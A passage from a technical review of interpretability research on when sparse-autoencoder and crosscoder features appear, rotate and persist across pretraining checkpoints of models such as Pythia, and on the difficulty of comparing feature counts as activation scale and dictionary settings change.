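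Latents for single tokens appear before latents for broader concepts. In Pythia-410M, Xu and colleagues found single-token latents even before training, as we would expect from the work of Heap and colleagues on random networks. Latents for broader concepts, such as user authentication, formed gradually. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) found a similar order in a Japanese and English model with 1.8 billion parameters. They trained separate SAEs at six checkpoints, from step 10 to step 988,240, and classified 100 latents from each by hand. Most early latents had no clear meaning. Single-token latents became common by the middle of training, and concept latents became more common later. Many latents in the middle checkpoints responded to only one language, while later ones often responded to the same idea in both.

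### When features appear, rotate and vanish

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, give more precise dates. They trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B across 32 checkpoints, and used the length of a latent's direction as a proxy for how strongly the feature is present. Some latents existed before training, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Latents for the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and those for repeated sequences mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100.

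Most latents also changed direction sharply around step 1,000, ending up almost perpendicular to their earlier directions. After that they turned more slowly. Xu and colleagues found that directions kept drifting even after a latent's meaning had settled, and stabilized only late in training. A change of direction does not by itself change superposition, because if all the directions rotated together, their overlaps and the number of features per dimension would stay the same. To see whether features became more crowded, we would need to compare directions with one another within each checkpoint.

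Most features lasted once they formed. Ge and colleagues found that most emergent latents had a substantial length in more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. They sampled early training more densely, so only 21 of their 32 checkpoints are from step 1,000 or later. A latent that formed at step 1,000 had to last almost to the end of training to pass 60 percent. The crosscoder is somewhat biased toward this result, because its limited dictionary favors reusing a latent across checkpoints.

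Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found more turnover among the latents that help a model make verbs agree with their subjects. They trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time from Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B. Pythia-1B's accuracy on this task rose from about chance after 128 million tokens to above 90 percent after 4 billion. Early in training, the important latents responded to particular word endings, such as "-ans". Later ones responded to groups such as plural nouns for people and, after 286 billion tokens, to prepositions and nouns formed from verbs. New latents kept becoming important even after accuracy stopped improving. However, this method measures a latent's effect on one task, so a latent can lose its importance while the feature remains in the layer.

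The output head also changes most in early training. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, fitted a crosscoder to its weights at 32 checkpoints and found that Pythia's head reorganized most between 0.4 and 1.1 percent of the way through training, or roughly steps 512 to 1,600. In three small models that differed only in the output head's learning rate, a higher rate made the head develop earlier but hardly changed the final loss. Comparisons of token overlap between early checkpoints could therefore reflect the head's learning rate.

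Their work also shows why outputs are a poor guide to when a feature appears. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gives "is" a higher probability than "are". If we apply the output head from the end of training to the same activation, "are" gets the higher probability. The activation already encodes that the subject is plural, but the early output head does not use this information correctly.

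*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) studied seven language models by keeping only a few components of a layer's activations and checking whether the model still behaved the same way. The checkpoints and layers at which a few components were enough differed between models, so timings measured in one model may not apply to others.

### The problem of changing settings

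None of these studies computed *F* at each checkpoint. If most features last and new ones keep appearing, *F* should rise during training, unless the features present at the start vanish at a similar rate. But the scale of the activations also changes during training, and this alone could raise *F* at a fixed λ. In a crosscoder, the penalty is biased against weak features, so a feature whose strength grows with the activations could seem to appear later than it does.

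Researchers can rescale checkpoints before comparing them. Inaba and colleagues scaled every token's activation to the same length, and *Learning to Read Out* centers and scales the output head's weights at each checkpoint. But the best dictionary settings may also change during training. Inaba and colleagues used 32,768 latents with 32 active per token at every checkpoint. If a typical token has more features later in training, a dictionary with these settings is more likely to split features at early checkpoints and merge them at late ones, so *F* could fall even though the model had learned more features.

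Bayazit and colleagues found that crosscoders have more dead latents when the checkpoints are far apart, which lowers the cap on *F*.

In a series of checkpoints, the step-0 checkpoint is a random-weight control. Computing *F* at step 0 and at each later checkpoint, with rescaled activations and several numbers of active latents, would show how much of the final value comes from training. The same procedure would work for the grokking experiment, which is small enough to repeat with many seeds.
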